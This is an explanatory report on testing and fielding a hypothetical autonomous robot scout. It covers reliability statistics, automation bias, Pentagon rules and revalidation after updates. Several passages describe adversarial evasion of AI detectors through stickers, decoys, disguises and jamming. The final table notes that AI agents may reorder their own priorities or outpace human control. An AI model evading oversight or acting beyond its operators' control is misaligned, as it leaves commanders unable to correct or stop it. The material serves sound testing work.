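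One of their examples was a fatal accident from that spring, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Nobody yet knew the cause, and a video from the pavement would have shown only that the car hardly slowed down. The National Transportation Safety Board later worked out the cause from the car's records. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its label for her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

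Successful runs need the same scrutiny. For example, range staff might hammer a white post into the ground beside each target so that they can find the place again. The scout reports a tank in all 40 runs, but when a tester lays the model's detections over the video, 12 of them turn out to be boxes around the post instead of the tank. The recorded detection rate would be 100%, although the scout found only 28 of the tanks, or 70%. The other 12 detections depended on posts that wouldn't be there in combat.

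The testers could have found the fault without records by removing the posts, but they had no reason to suspect the posts while every run succeeded.

Testers can also learn by causing faults on purpose. They might freeze the camera's picture halfway along a route, or fill the computer's memory, and check whether the scout detects the fault and what it does next. If it keeps reporting clear road from a frozen picture, it fails the requirement to report what it can't see as unsearched. The equipment for these tests has to be part of the design, because a team that asks for it after the first unexplained failure may find that the software never kept the information they need.

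### Testing with soldiers

The scout's reports are useful only if a soldier can handle them and knows when to doubt them. One common measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Testers can also time how quickly the soldier answers the radio while supervising the scout, which helps because people under pressure don't always notice how much they are missing.

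Workload grows quickly because scouts often need their operator's attention at the same time. If each scout needs attention for 20 seconds in every two minutes, one operator could in theory supervise six, but only if their requests never overlapped. With just four scouts, and requests arriving independently, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the other three already needs attention when a new request arrives. In combat the requests would probably come together, because all four scouts would meet the enemy at about the same time.

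Testers then measure when soldiers accept a report and when they override it. Suppose a soldier reviews 100 reports, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and accepts 78 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The soldier adds little protection because they accept 70% of the machine's mistakes, even though their 92% overall agreement with it might sound like healthy trust.

Psychologists have studied over-reliance on automation for decades. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students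 followed it about two-thirds of the time.

People may follow a machine in an emergency even after watching it fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them the robot went straight there, and for the other half it went into the wrong room first. The experimenters then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the door the volunteers had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

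All 13 volunteers who had just watched the robot get lost still followed it, though the sample is too small to rule out that as many as a fifth of such people would ignore it. The volunteers weren't soldiers, and some may have assumed that a building's emergency robot knew about an exit they didn't. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on soldiers to become suspicious on their own.

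In 2003, Army Patriot air-defence units in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. John Hawley, an ARL psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army, blamed the accidents partly on uncritical trust in the automation and on training that didn't prepare crews to supervise it.

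A user trial has to include mistakes by the machine to measure whether soldiers catch them. If only one report in 100 is wrong, a soldier who reviews 50 reports will probably see no mistakes. Testers can add false reports, but soldiers who see a mistake every ten minutes will be more alert than those who see one a week. It is best to run the trial at several error rates and measure how the share of mistakes that soldiers catch changes with the rate.

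Informal trials are useful for simpler questions. In March 2026, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment used several companies' ground robots in infantry tasks in Germany, as Saldivar (2026) reports in *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge*. Such a trial can show, for example, that soldiers can't work a touchscreen in gloves. But soldiers may like a robot even if it makes them slower. The Department of Defense recommends comparing autonomous systems with the standards people already have to meet. For the scout, that would mean sending human scouts down the same route.

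### Testing against an opponent

A soldier doesn't have to understand neural networks to defeat the scout. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days improving a system that detected people, while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the eight Marines to reach the system without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

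The story is second-hand and covers only eight attempts. By the formula for faultless runs, a system that catches up to 31% of such tricks could still miss all eight by luck. But the story shows how little six days of cooperative testing revealed, because everyone had walked normally and the engineers had measured only how well the system detected people walking that way.

Researchers have also altered objects in ways that hardly confuse a person but mislead a network. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that a few stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to mislabel it in 85% of video frames from a moving car. Another team found that similar signs didn't fool standard object detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole picture. Eykholt's group then designed new signs for that task, and a popular detector missed them in 86% of frames indoors and 64% outdoors. The networks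 are old now, but testers can still learn from these results, because the detectors appeared resistant only until someone designed an attack for them.

Decoys cause false reports instead of preventing correct ones. Suppose the enemy parks 40 inflatable tanks among 20 real ones, and the scout reports 19 of the real tanks and 32 of the decoys. Its detection rate is still 95%, but only 37% of its reports are correct. A trial without decoys would not show a commander this weakness.

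Jamming can ruin a system that worked very well in tests. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the Excalibur artillery shell, which uses satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6%.

The scout's operating envelope excludes jamming of satellite navigation, but its testers should still find out what happens when it loses the signal. If it estimates its position from the rotation of its wheels, with an error of 2% of the distance travelled, it will be 80 metres out after 4 km, which is enough for it to report a tank on the wrong side of a road. It should at least report that its position has become uncertain. False signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because the scout may not detect that anything is wrong.

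A trial should give the opponent time to learn. Suppose an opposing force hides 20 tanks a day for four days, and the scout finds 19, then 15, then 11, then 11. It finds 70% overall, but the 55% it finds over the last two days is probably a better forecast of how it would perform in a long war. Testers should also state what the opponent knew about the scout, because a force that has never seen it will do worse than one that has captured a scout and practised against it.

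During a multinational exercise, soldiers playing the enemy used the US Army's experimental Origin robots. The project team then identified the moments when the robots had done especially well and looked for ways to counter them, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise*. Most teams study failures, but successes also need study because an enemy will work hardest to counter whatever has just succeeded against it.

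Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defence research, worked with ARL on a demonstration in which a team of robots had to reach a target without an opposing force detecting them. The robots started with limited information about the ground and the threats, and changed their plans as they learned more. The scout would also need to adapt its plans to avoid detection, and testers could measure how far it gets before someone spots it.

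### What the field trials measured

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. AI programs began flying it in December 2022, with safety pilots on board. DARPA reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

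DARPA's test flights are good evidence that programs trained in simulation can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft while following safety rules. They aren't evidence that the programs fight better than people, because DARPA did not publish who won. The developers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This was an efficient way to improve the software, but it means the flights did not all test the same system.

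RACER has published more quantitative results for ground vehicles. In one early experiment, its teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles each and reached about 25 miles per hour, according to DARPA (2023). DARPA counted completed runs, but calculating a completion rate also requires the number abandoned. If teams attempted no other runs, and the runs were independent, the results would support a reliability of about 95%. The programme's manager said people had intervened less than before but gave no figure.

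In November 2025, RACER vehicles took part in a live exercise against an opposing side at the National Training Center in California. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes how soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, playing the enemy, sent the vehicles ahead on long-range reconnaissance. This is very close to a scout's job, with real users and real opponents. DARPA believes its final RACER experiment, at the same centre, proved the software's approach to perception. To judge whether that perception is good enough for a scout, a tester would want to know how many vehicles the robots passed without detecting, but there is no public figure.

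Four RACER vehicles hunted for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill using satellite images and stopping halfway when it detected a possible target. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but a human operator had to approve any attack. U.S. European Command requested the demonstration, although Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies.

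Jason Gregory of DARPA told Campbell and Slayton that the aim was to discover the vehicles' potential value and the technical challenges. The demonstration suited that aim because it showed that satellite images, four vehicles and one operator could work together. It is almost worthless as a measure of reliability, because by the formula for faultless runs, one success is consistent with a system that succeeds one time in 20. No public figures exist for false reports, missed targets or the operator's workload. DARPA planned another test in December to collect soldiers' opinions, according to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

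In trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026, the Army tested autonomous systems for breaching, which means clearing a path through mines and other obstacles, often under fire. Soldiers planned routes on a computer and sent autonomous trucks to carry out the breach, one with an explosive line charge to clear the way. Another truck shot down drones within seconds, with a human authorising its weapon, as Allums (2026) reports in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*. A reporter at the trials watched the gun destroy two flying targets, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

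Two hits out of two would support only the claim that the success rate is at least 22%. The Army hasn't published how many drones got through, how often people had to help the trucks, or how many mines remained in the cleared lanes, which matters most to the soldiers who drive through next. The public evidence shows only that the parts can work together on a range. The equipment may still be a "fight-tonight" capability, as an officer quoted by Allums called it.

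Trials like this serve a different purpose from formal tests. Colonel Tom Monaghan, who directs the Army's Joint Innovation Outpost, told Axios that equipment that is perfect tomorrow is no use to a unit leaving today. Soldiers and engineers who spend two weeks together can fix many faults that a formal test would only record months later. They could also keep a simple log of every attempt, every human intervention and every unexploded mine without slowing down much.

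The Army will soon have another chance to publish such numbers. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under enemy observation and fire, and it plans an assessment in early 2027, according to Oliverio's *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026).

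## Deciding whether to field the system

The robot scout has finished its last 30 trial routes without a failure, and a brigade that leaves for Europe in two months wants twelve. The testers report what they found, and someone else decides whether to field the scouts, weighing that report against the danger of sending the brigade without them.

### Who signs

In a large programme, the decision belongs to the milestone decision authority, a senior official who approves each stage from development to full production. By law, the biggest programmes can't enter full production until the operational test office has told Congress whether testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable. A programme of twelve unarmed robots would be far too small for that requirement to apply, so Army officials would decide.

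The Army calls its permission to issue equipment a materiel release. A full release means the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. Equipment with known shortcomings can get a conditional release if there is a plan to fix them, and a commander with a pressing need can ask for an urgent release. The scout's file would contain ATEC's evaluation and safety findings, plans for training and repairs, and a list of the remaining hazards. An assurance case, if the programme has one, should connect these documents.

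Somebody also has to accept each remaining hazard. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, grades hazards by severity and probability. For a hazard that could kill someone, its example scale and the department's usual rules work like this:

| Probability | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
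| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

The scout's worst hazard is reporting a road as clear when a tank is covering it. Thirty runs without that error are consistent with a rate of up to 9.5% per route, so on this evidence the risk is high. Testers would need 2,995 runs without the error to show that the risk is serious rather than high. A programme manager who doesn't want to ask the Army's top acquisition official to accept a high risk will be tempted to enter a rate of "1 in 10,000" based on engineering judgement.

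The standard has separate rules for software, on the grounds that the probability of a software failure may be impossible to estimate reliably. If software directly controls something that could kill, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. A team that skips any of this has to record a high risk. But an engineer can read all the code that runs a neural network without learning that the network misses, for example, tanks under wet netting.

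The officials who approve fielding may soon change. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command with its own powers to buy equipment. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 31 December for discussing those powers with Congress, and said the secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't pass a law (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin work by October 2027. If one headquarters both buys the systems and decides whether they are ready, independent testing will matter more.

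### If the scout carried a gun

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover unarmed vehicles. If the scout carried a machine gun, the rules would depend on who selects the targets. If a soldier selects each target and the scout only aims and fires, it is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs only the normal approval. If the scout can select and engage targets on its own after a soldier switches it on, it is an autonomous weapon, even if the soldier can stop it.

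Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Some weapons, mainly defensive ones, are exempt. For example, a gun that shot down drones attacking the scout would not need this review if a soldier supervised it.

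Before fielding, the three officials have to verify that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force;
- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use;
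- trained operators can readily understand its controls and its status;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The directive also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, so the Pentagon formally asks for some understanding as well as performance. But the directive doesn't define a sufficient explanation, and a builder could offer a heat map highlighting a turret without showing that the map predicts anything. The directive also sets no numerical limit on failures, and requires only that unintended attacks be reduced to "acceptable levels".

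Excluding unarmed vehicles makes less sense when the scout's reports go straight to an artillery battery. A false report could then kill people as surely as a machine gun could, although a human may still approve the strike. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon would need a new definition to treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as one weapon.

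The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Lawmakers have drafted a section of federal law to require notice of such waivers. Georgetown University's AGORA database reproduces it as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, followed by yearly reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

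Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update to the January 2023 directive would compress testing. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire, and pointed out that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians to get American forces expelled from a base. That is a good reason to test a weapon against deception even if its ordinary error rate is low. Reviewing the directive yearly could also help, since the 2023 version was bound to miss a lot.

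### What operational testers have to check

The scout does fall under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and, unlike the two guidebooks, is binding.

The manual adds an independent test set, which the testers do not share, to the usual training, validation and test sets. This set has to represent real operations and include some examples unlike the training data, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. For the scout, it might include images of tanks under wet netting, even if the developers had never photographed any.

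The independent set must have no "common instance" with the developers' data. Read literally, that rule would allow neighbouring frames from the same film to be split between the two sets, so testers who want to prevent leakage will need a stricter one.

The programme manager must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. The testers also have to help write the contract, so that the manufacturer can't withhold this information later. Tests of how well the system survives attack must include attacks on the AI itself, such as tampering with its training data.

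The manual leaves each test organisation to decide how much testing is enough, but suggests two kinds of measure: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of conditions found in real operations. A test of the scout with plenty of rain and netting, but never both at once, would do badly on the second.

Testers also have to evaluate interpretability, which the manual defines as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions. They must find out how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They could play soldiers recordings from the trial, stop each one just before the scout acts, and ask what it will do next. The soldiers might be right in 36 out of 40 ordinary situations but only 9 out of 20 outside the envelope, where they most need to understand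 the scout.

This is the closest the rules come to requiring that a model both work and be understood. But they set no minimum for how well people must understand it, so ATEC could report that nobody knows why the scout misses some tanks, and the Army could still field it.

The manual covers the scout's recognition model, but not generative AI or reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. If the planner learned to drive that way in a simulator, the manual has no equivalent procedures for it. The department planned to add them when the methods matured.

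It isn't clear whether the manual still applies in full. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its testing requirements, and the office that wrote the manual has lost most of its civilian staff. A programme team should check which parts of the manual still apply before relying on it.

### Seven days, sixty days and five days

ATEC calls its new approach a Continuous Evaluation Campaign. Evaluators start with the decision Army leaders face and ask what those leaders need to know, where they can accept risk and what can wait. The evaluators keep a running estimate as evidence arrives from any suitable source, including manufacturers. Gaydon and Barrett promise a full report within 60 days of an operational event, in addition to the seven-day briefing on first results.

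This should prevent the old problem of thorough reports arriving after the decision, but it creates new ones. In seven days, the scout's testers can count its detections and watch the video of each tank it missed. An official who decides on day eight probably won't know why it missed them, because finding out requires editing images, rerunning the model and testing a prediction outdoors. Evidence from manufacturers also needs careful weighting, since the Stryker was less reliable in soldiers' hands than its developmental test miles had suggested.

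ATEC's merger of its evaluators and operational testers has similar benefits and drawbacks. Previously, the two groups could report separately on a complex programme, one after the other. A single report is faster and avoids some repetition, but a second team sometimes notices what the first missed. The merged command is still independent of the manufacturer and the programme office, which matters more than keeping the two groups separate.

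The four years that ATEC reports for the SGT STOUT air-defence vehicle run from 2018, when the Army identified the need, to 2022, when four units received early versions. ATEC began developmental testing in 2020. The exercises in which it watched soldiers operate and maintain the vehicle took place in 2024, to support a decision on full production planned for fiscal 2026. Fielding early versions about two years before those exercises was a reasonable risk with a crewed vehicle that used an existing chassis and missiles, because the crews could notice when something was wrong and report it. The soldiers using the scout may be several kilometres away when it drives past a tank, so they may not notice the failure.

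Soldiers can also use equipment before anyone decides to field it. ATEC issues a safety release for tests and experiments with equipment the Army hasn't formally adopted. Its evaluators identify the hazards, check through tests or analysis that the precautions work, and estimate the remaining risk. *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) explains that a release used to specify one unit, one place and an expiry date. Now it lists the risk of each hazard with and without precautions, so that the unit's commander can choose. ATEC has also delegated signing to the lowest level and waived some releases.

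Letting commanders choose is sensible, since they know what the experiment is for. But a release can now last indefinitely if nobody changes the hardware or software. That is reasonable for a hazard like a battery fire, because the battery is much the same in July and January, but an unchanged learned model can become dangerous when its surroundings change, for example after snow falls.

In April 2026 ATEC took five days to issue a safety confirmation, a statement of its safety findings, for Skyhammer, a British system that shoots down drones. An air-defence brigade needed the confirmation for a demonstration overseas. The test manager, Karen Mannix, who had nearly 20 years' experience, reviewed the manuals and got answers to outstanding questions from the manufacturer (Harris, 2026, *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*). ATEC made its own technical assessment in June,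 partly to validate the confirmation.

Five days may well be enough for a supervised demonstration of a weapon whose main dangers are familiar. A careful reader can find an unsafe launch procedure in the manual. But the method can reveal only hazards that the manufacturer knows about or that an expert can infer from the documents. A five-day confirmation for the scout would probably cover the battery, wheels and emergency stop, but it wouldn't reveal that the scout reports a road as clear when its lens is muddy, unless somebody had already tested it with a muddy lens.

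### Fewer people to check

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work not required by law. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

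The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. The testing office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 posts afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). An official quoted at the time of the order counted only 82 civilians beforehand, but the office lost well over half on either count.

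The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous few years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided it no longer needed to watch others, so not every removal reflects weaker scrutiny. But the staff shrank faster than the list, and the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from 2.5 before the cuts to 5.8 afterwards. These ratios are rough, because they count administrators and leave out military staff.

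The officers who assess individual programmes told auditors that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports their warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the cuts removed the senior civilians who had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms, which affected how relevant the services considered the office.

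Much of this evidence comes from the office's own staff, who are not neutral about cuts to it. Their account is still plausible, because someone who knows tanks but not electronic warfare won't ask the right questions about a jammer. It is also hard to count faults that nobody recorded.

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in combat. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, reports that the programmes the office has now dropped include operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

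The office's staff also fear that the services could avoid some tests by using the "middle tier" route, a faster way to buy equipment that is close to ready. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes, whether the director has enough control over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data instead of a contractor's. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload.

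None of this would directly affect a programme as small as the scout, because the office would probably never have overseen it. The main independent check would be ATEC, which is under orders to work faster.

### What delay costs

People who want faster fielding have a strong case. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make buying them its top priority until May 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many soldiers and Marines in lighter vehicles. Enemies also adapt quickly, so a perfect defence against last year's drones may be useless. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth corrected and reissued a memo meant to speed up approval of weapons against drones.

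The delay in Iraq, though, came mostly from officials deciding whether to buy the vehicles, and little of it came from testers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) makes a similar point about large programmes, which now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. According to GAO, the plans were unrealistic from the start and testing only exposed this, although programmes often blame the delays on problems found in testing.

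GAO's 13 recommendations would keep testers and involve them earlier, when the Pentagon and the services plan a purchase. GAO also recommended testing in repeated cycles, using detailed computer models of each system, and continually asking users what they think. The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO didn't assess Hegseth's November 2025 order to reduce test oversight because it had sent the Pentagon its draft months earlier. ATEC's campaigns already do much of what GAO recommended, and they don't depend on cutting the operational test office.

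A calculation with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to field a system quickly. Human scouts lose two soldiers per 100 routes. On one route in 100 they also miss a tank, which then kills five soldiers in the column behind them, bringing the total to seven deaths per 100 routes. A good robot scout misses a tank on 0.2% of routes, which leads to one death per 100 routes, while a bad one misses a tank on 5% of routes, which leads to 25.

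If the Army waits while the brigade drives another 100 routes, six more people will die if the robot scout is good, and 18 fewer if it is bad. Fielding it now therefore saves more lives on average only if the chance that it is good exceeds 75%. Thirty faultless runs, each as hard as a real route, would raise an official's confidence that the scout is good from 50% to 81%, which is enough to field it. An official who started at 40% would end just below 75% and should wait. So two reasonable people can read the same trial report and disagree about fielding the scout because they began with different opinions of it. A tested explanation of how the scout finds tanks, or fails to, is one of the few things that could bring those opinions closer.

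If the brigade records every fatal error and stops using the scout after the first, a bad scout would cost about four extra lives instead of 18, and the confidence needed to justify fielding it drops to about 40%. Fast fielding is much easier to defend when somebody keeps records and has the authority to act on them. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 makes the operational test office, which now has 30 civilians, responsible for setting standards for such records.

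### Questions to ask after 30 faultless runs

An official with the scout's file and an impatient brigade could reasonably ask:

- How many independent results are there? Thirty faultless runs support a reliability of about 90.5%, which is well short of 99%. If five scouts went out together on six mornings and the weather decided everything, there are really six results, and they support only 61%.
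- Were all 30 runs of the version the brigade will get? If the developers updated the software after run 18, only 12 runs certainly count, and they support 78%.
- What will the brigade meet that the trial didn't include? It leaves in two months. If that means a European winter, much of its work will be outside the scout's operating envelope.
- How many vehicles did the scout miss or wrongly report? It can finish every route and still drive past half the tanks.
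- How often did the safety monitor or a soldier step in?
- Did anyone try to beat it, and what did they know about it?
- Can the engineers explain the misses, and has their explanation correctly predicted a result that they didn't already know? If not, the official should assume that the same misses could turn up in places nobody has tried.
- How do human scouts do on the same route? The official can't tell whether 90% is good or bad without that figure.
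- How many of the scout's false reports do the soldiers catch?
- Who accepted the risk that the scout will call a covered road clear, and did the testers who disagreed get to say so in writing?
- Who in the brigade will log the first serious error, who will read the log, and can that person take all twelve scouts off the road the same day?

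## Keeping test evidence valid when the system changes

Suppose the Army waits for a longer trial, and the scout finishes 299 routes without a failure, enough to show 99% reliability. The brigade takes twelve scouts to Europe in October. In December it snows. The operating envelope excludes snow, but the brigade still needs its scouts, so the developers retrain the recognition network with 5,000 new photographs of vehicles in snow and send out the update. Every scout now runs a network that wasn't tested on any of the trial routes.

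### Why a passed test ages

Retraining is the easiest change to deal with, because somebody decides to do it and can tell the testers. Enemies can change the conditions a system operates in without warning. Russian jamming, for example, ruined the Excalibur shell's accuracy within weeks, although the shell itself hadn't changed.

Some newer systems also change while they run. An AI agent that stores notes about last week's patrols will use them this week, so it may behave differently even though nobody has changed its software. Armies usually retest after a declared change, but Richard and colleagues point out that a growing memory never triggers a retest.

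Language models change too fast for traditional testing, even when the changes are declared. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. A trial as long as the scout's takes 75 days at four runs a day. Kane and Chaudhry call testing once and deploying forever obsolete for such models. They also think that rushing is self-defeating, because soldiers learn to avoid a model when nobody has worked out how it fails.

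### What survives the retraining

The testers don't have to throw away everything they learned about the scout. What they can keep depends on whether the new network could have changed the result:

| Evidence from before the update | Does it still count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the battery, wheels and brakes | Yes | These parts are the same |
| Tests of the safety monitor | Yes | It uses the laser scanner, not the network |
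| 299 finished routes | Partly | The planner acts on the network's detections |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | No | They describe the old network |
| Explanations of past misses | Not until retested | The new network may rely on different features |

The finished routes are the most expensive evidence, so they deserve the most effort. If the testers recorded the camera and laser data, they can play the recordings to the new software and compare its commands with the original ones. Suppose the commands match throughout 280 of the recordings. In the other 19, the new network reports a vehicle that the old one didn't, and the planner stops the scout to watch it. The rest of each of those recordings is no use, because a stopped scout would have seen something else. The testers therefore drive those 19 routes again. If the scout finishes them all, the testers can argue that the new version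 would have finished all 299.

That argument assumes that the same commands lead to the same journey and that the new network runs as fast as the old one on the scout's own computer. Engineers can check the speed with a bench test in an afternoon.

Without recordings, the testers could count each old run as half a run in a Bayesian calculation, and would then need 148 new faultless runs. But they would have little reason to choose a half instead of a tenth, and a tenth would require 268 new faultless runs.

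Testers can reuse the test pictures after an update, as long as they compare the old and new networks picture by picture. If the old network finds 950 of 1,000 armoured vehicles and the new one finds 960, the new network may have found 40 that the old one missed and missed 30 that the old one found. If most of those 30 were under netting and few of the 40 were, the new network is worse at finding camouflaged vehicles despite its higher score. The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who retrain every month and keep whichever version scores best on it gradually turn it into a validation set.

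Retesting an explanation takes little work, because the 800 edited pictures of tanks and tractors on roads and grass already exist. If moving a tank to grass still lowers the network's score by 44 percentage points, the old explanation still holds. Testers can also use an explanation to decide where to look. If the old network relied on the outline of the tracks, and the new photographs show tracks buried in snow, the new network has probably learned to use something else, and the testers should find out what.

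The trial included no snow, so there is no earlier evidence about snow to keep valid, and the claim that the scout works in it needs its own trial.

### Monitoring, staged release and expiry dates

Software on the scout can record the brightness of its pictures, the network's confidence and the number of reports per route, and raise an alarm when any of these differs greatly from its value in the trial. This would detect the first snowfall but could easily miss a new kind of camouflage, because a tank the network overlooks produces no report and the picture around it looks ordinary.

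The brigade can measure misses by parking its own tanks beside the route. A simple rule would be to withdraw the scouts after three misses in ten checks. Under that rule, scouts that still detect 95% of tanks have about a 1% chance of being withdrawn, while scouts whose detection rate has dropped to 60% have an 83% chance. The check is less reliable if the parked tanks don't look like the enemy's, so if the enemy has started welding cages onto turrets, the brigade needs to do the same.

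A staged release limits the harm a bad update can do. At first the new network runs on the scouts alongside the old one without affecting anything, and soldiers review the pictures on which the two disagree. Then one scout uses it for 20 routes. If the update causes a failure on 5% of routes, that scout has a 64% chance of failing at least once, and would fail once on average. Twelve scouts driving 20 routes each would fail about twelve times. Each stage has to last long enough to include bad weather, and the scouts need to keep the old version so they can go back to it.

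Expiry dates cover changes that nobody notices. The scout's detection results might expire after six months, after any change to the network, or when the enemy captures a scout, whichever comes first. Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues want defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They also suggest borrowing from medical regulators, who let manufacturers agree a plan for limited changes in advance. The scout's plan could allow retraining without a field trial if the new network is the same size, keeps the same operating envelope and, in every condition, still finds at least 99% of the vehicles the old one found. The December update would not qualify because it extends the envelope.

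### The assumptions that AI agents weaken

Armed forces are buying AI agents built on language models for command and control. This is the work of directing forces, including tracking units, drafting plans and assigning tasks.

To find out whether existing test methods can cope, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted only if its source made clear what it examined, when, and against what criterion. The researchers then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. Their review, published in August 2026, identifies eight assumptions and concludes that agents weaken all of them:

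| Testers assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| they can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each one | it makes up new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| they know its inputs when they design the test | it chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| it connects to a fixed set of systems | it can gain tools and helper agents after the test |
| repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | each step affects the next, and memories carry over |
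| results stay valid until someone declares a change | its memory changes its behaviour without an update |
| its objective stays fixed | it reorders its own priorities as events unfold |
| tests of the parts predict the whole | agents send each other messages that nobody specified |
| a human operator can keep it under control | it may act too fast, or change too much, to follow |

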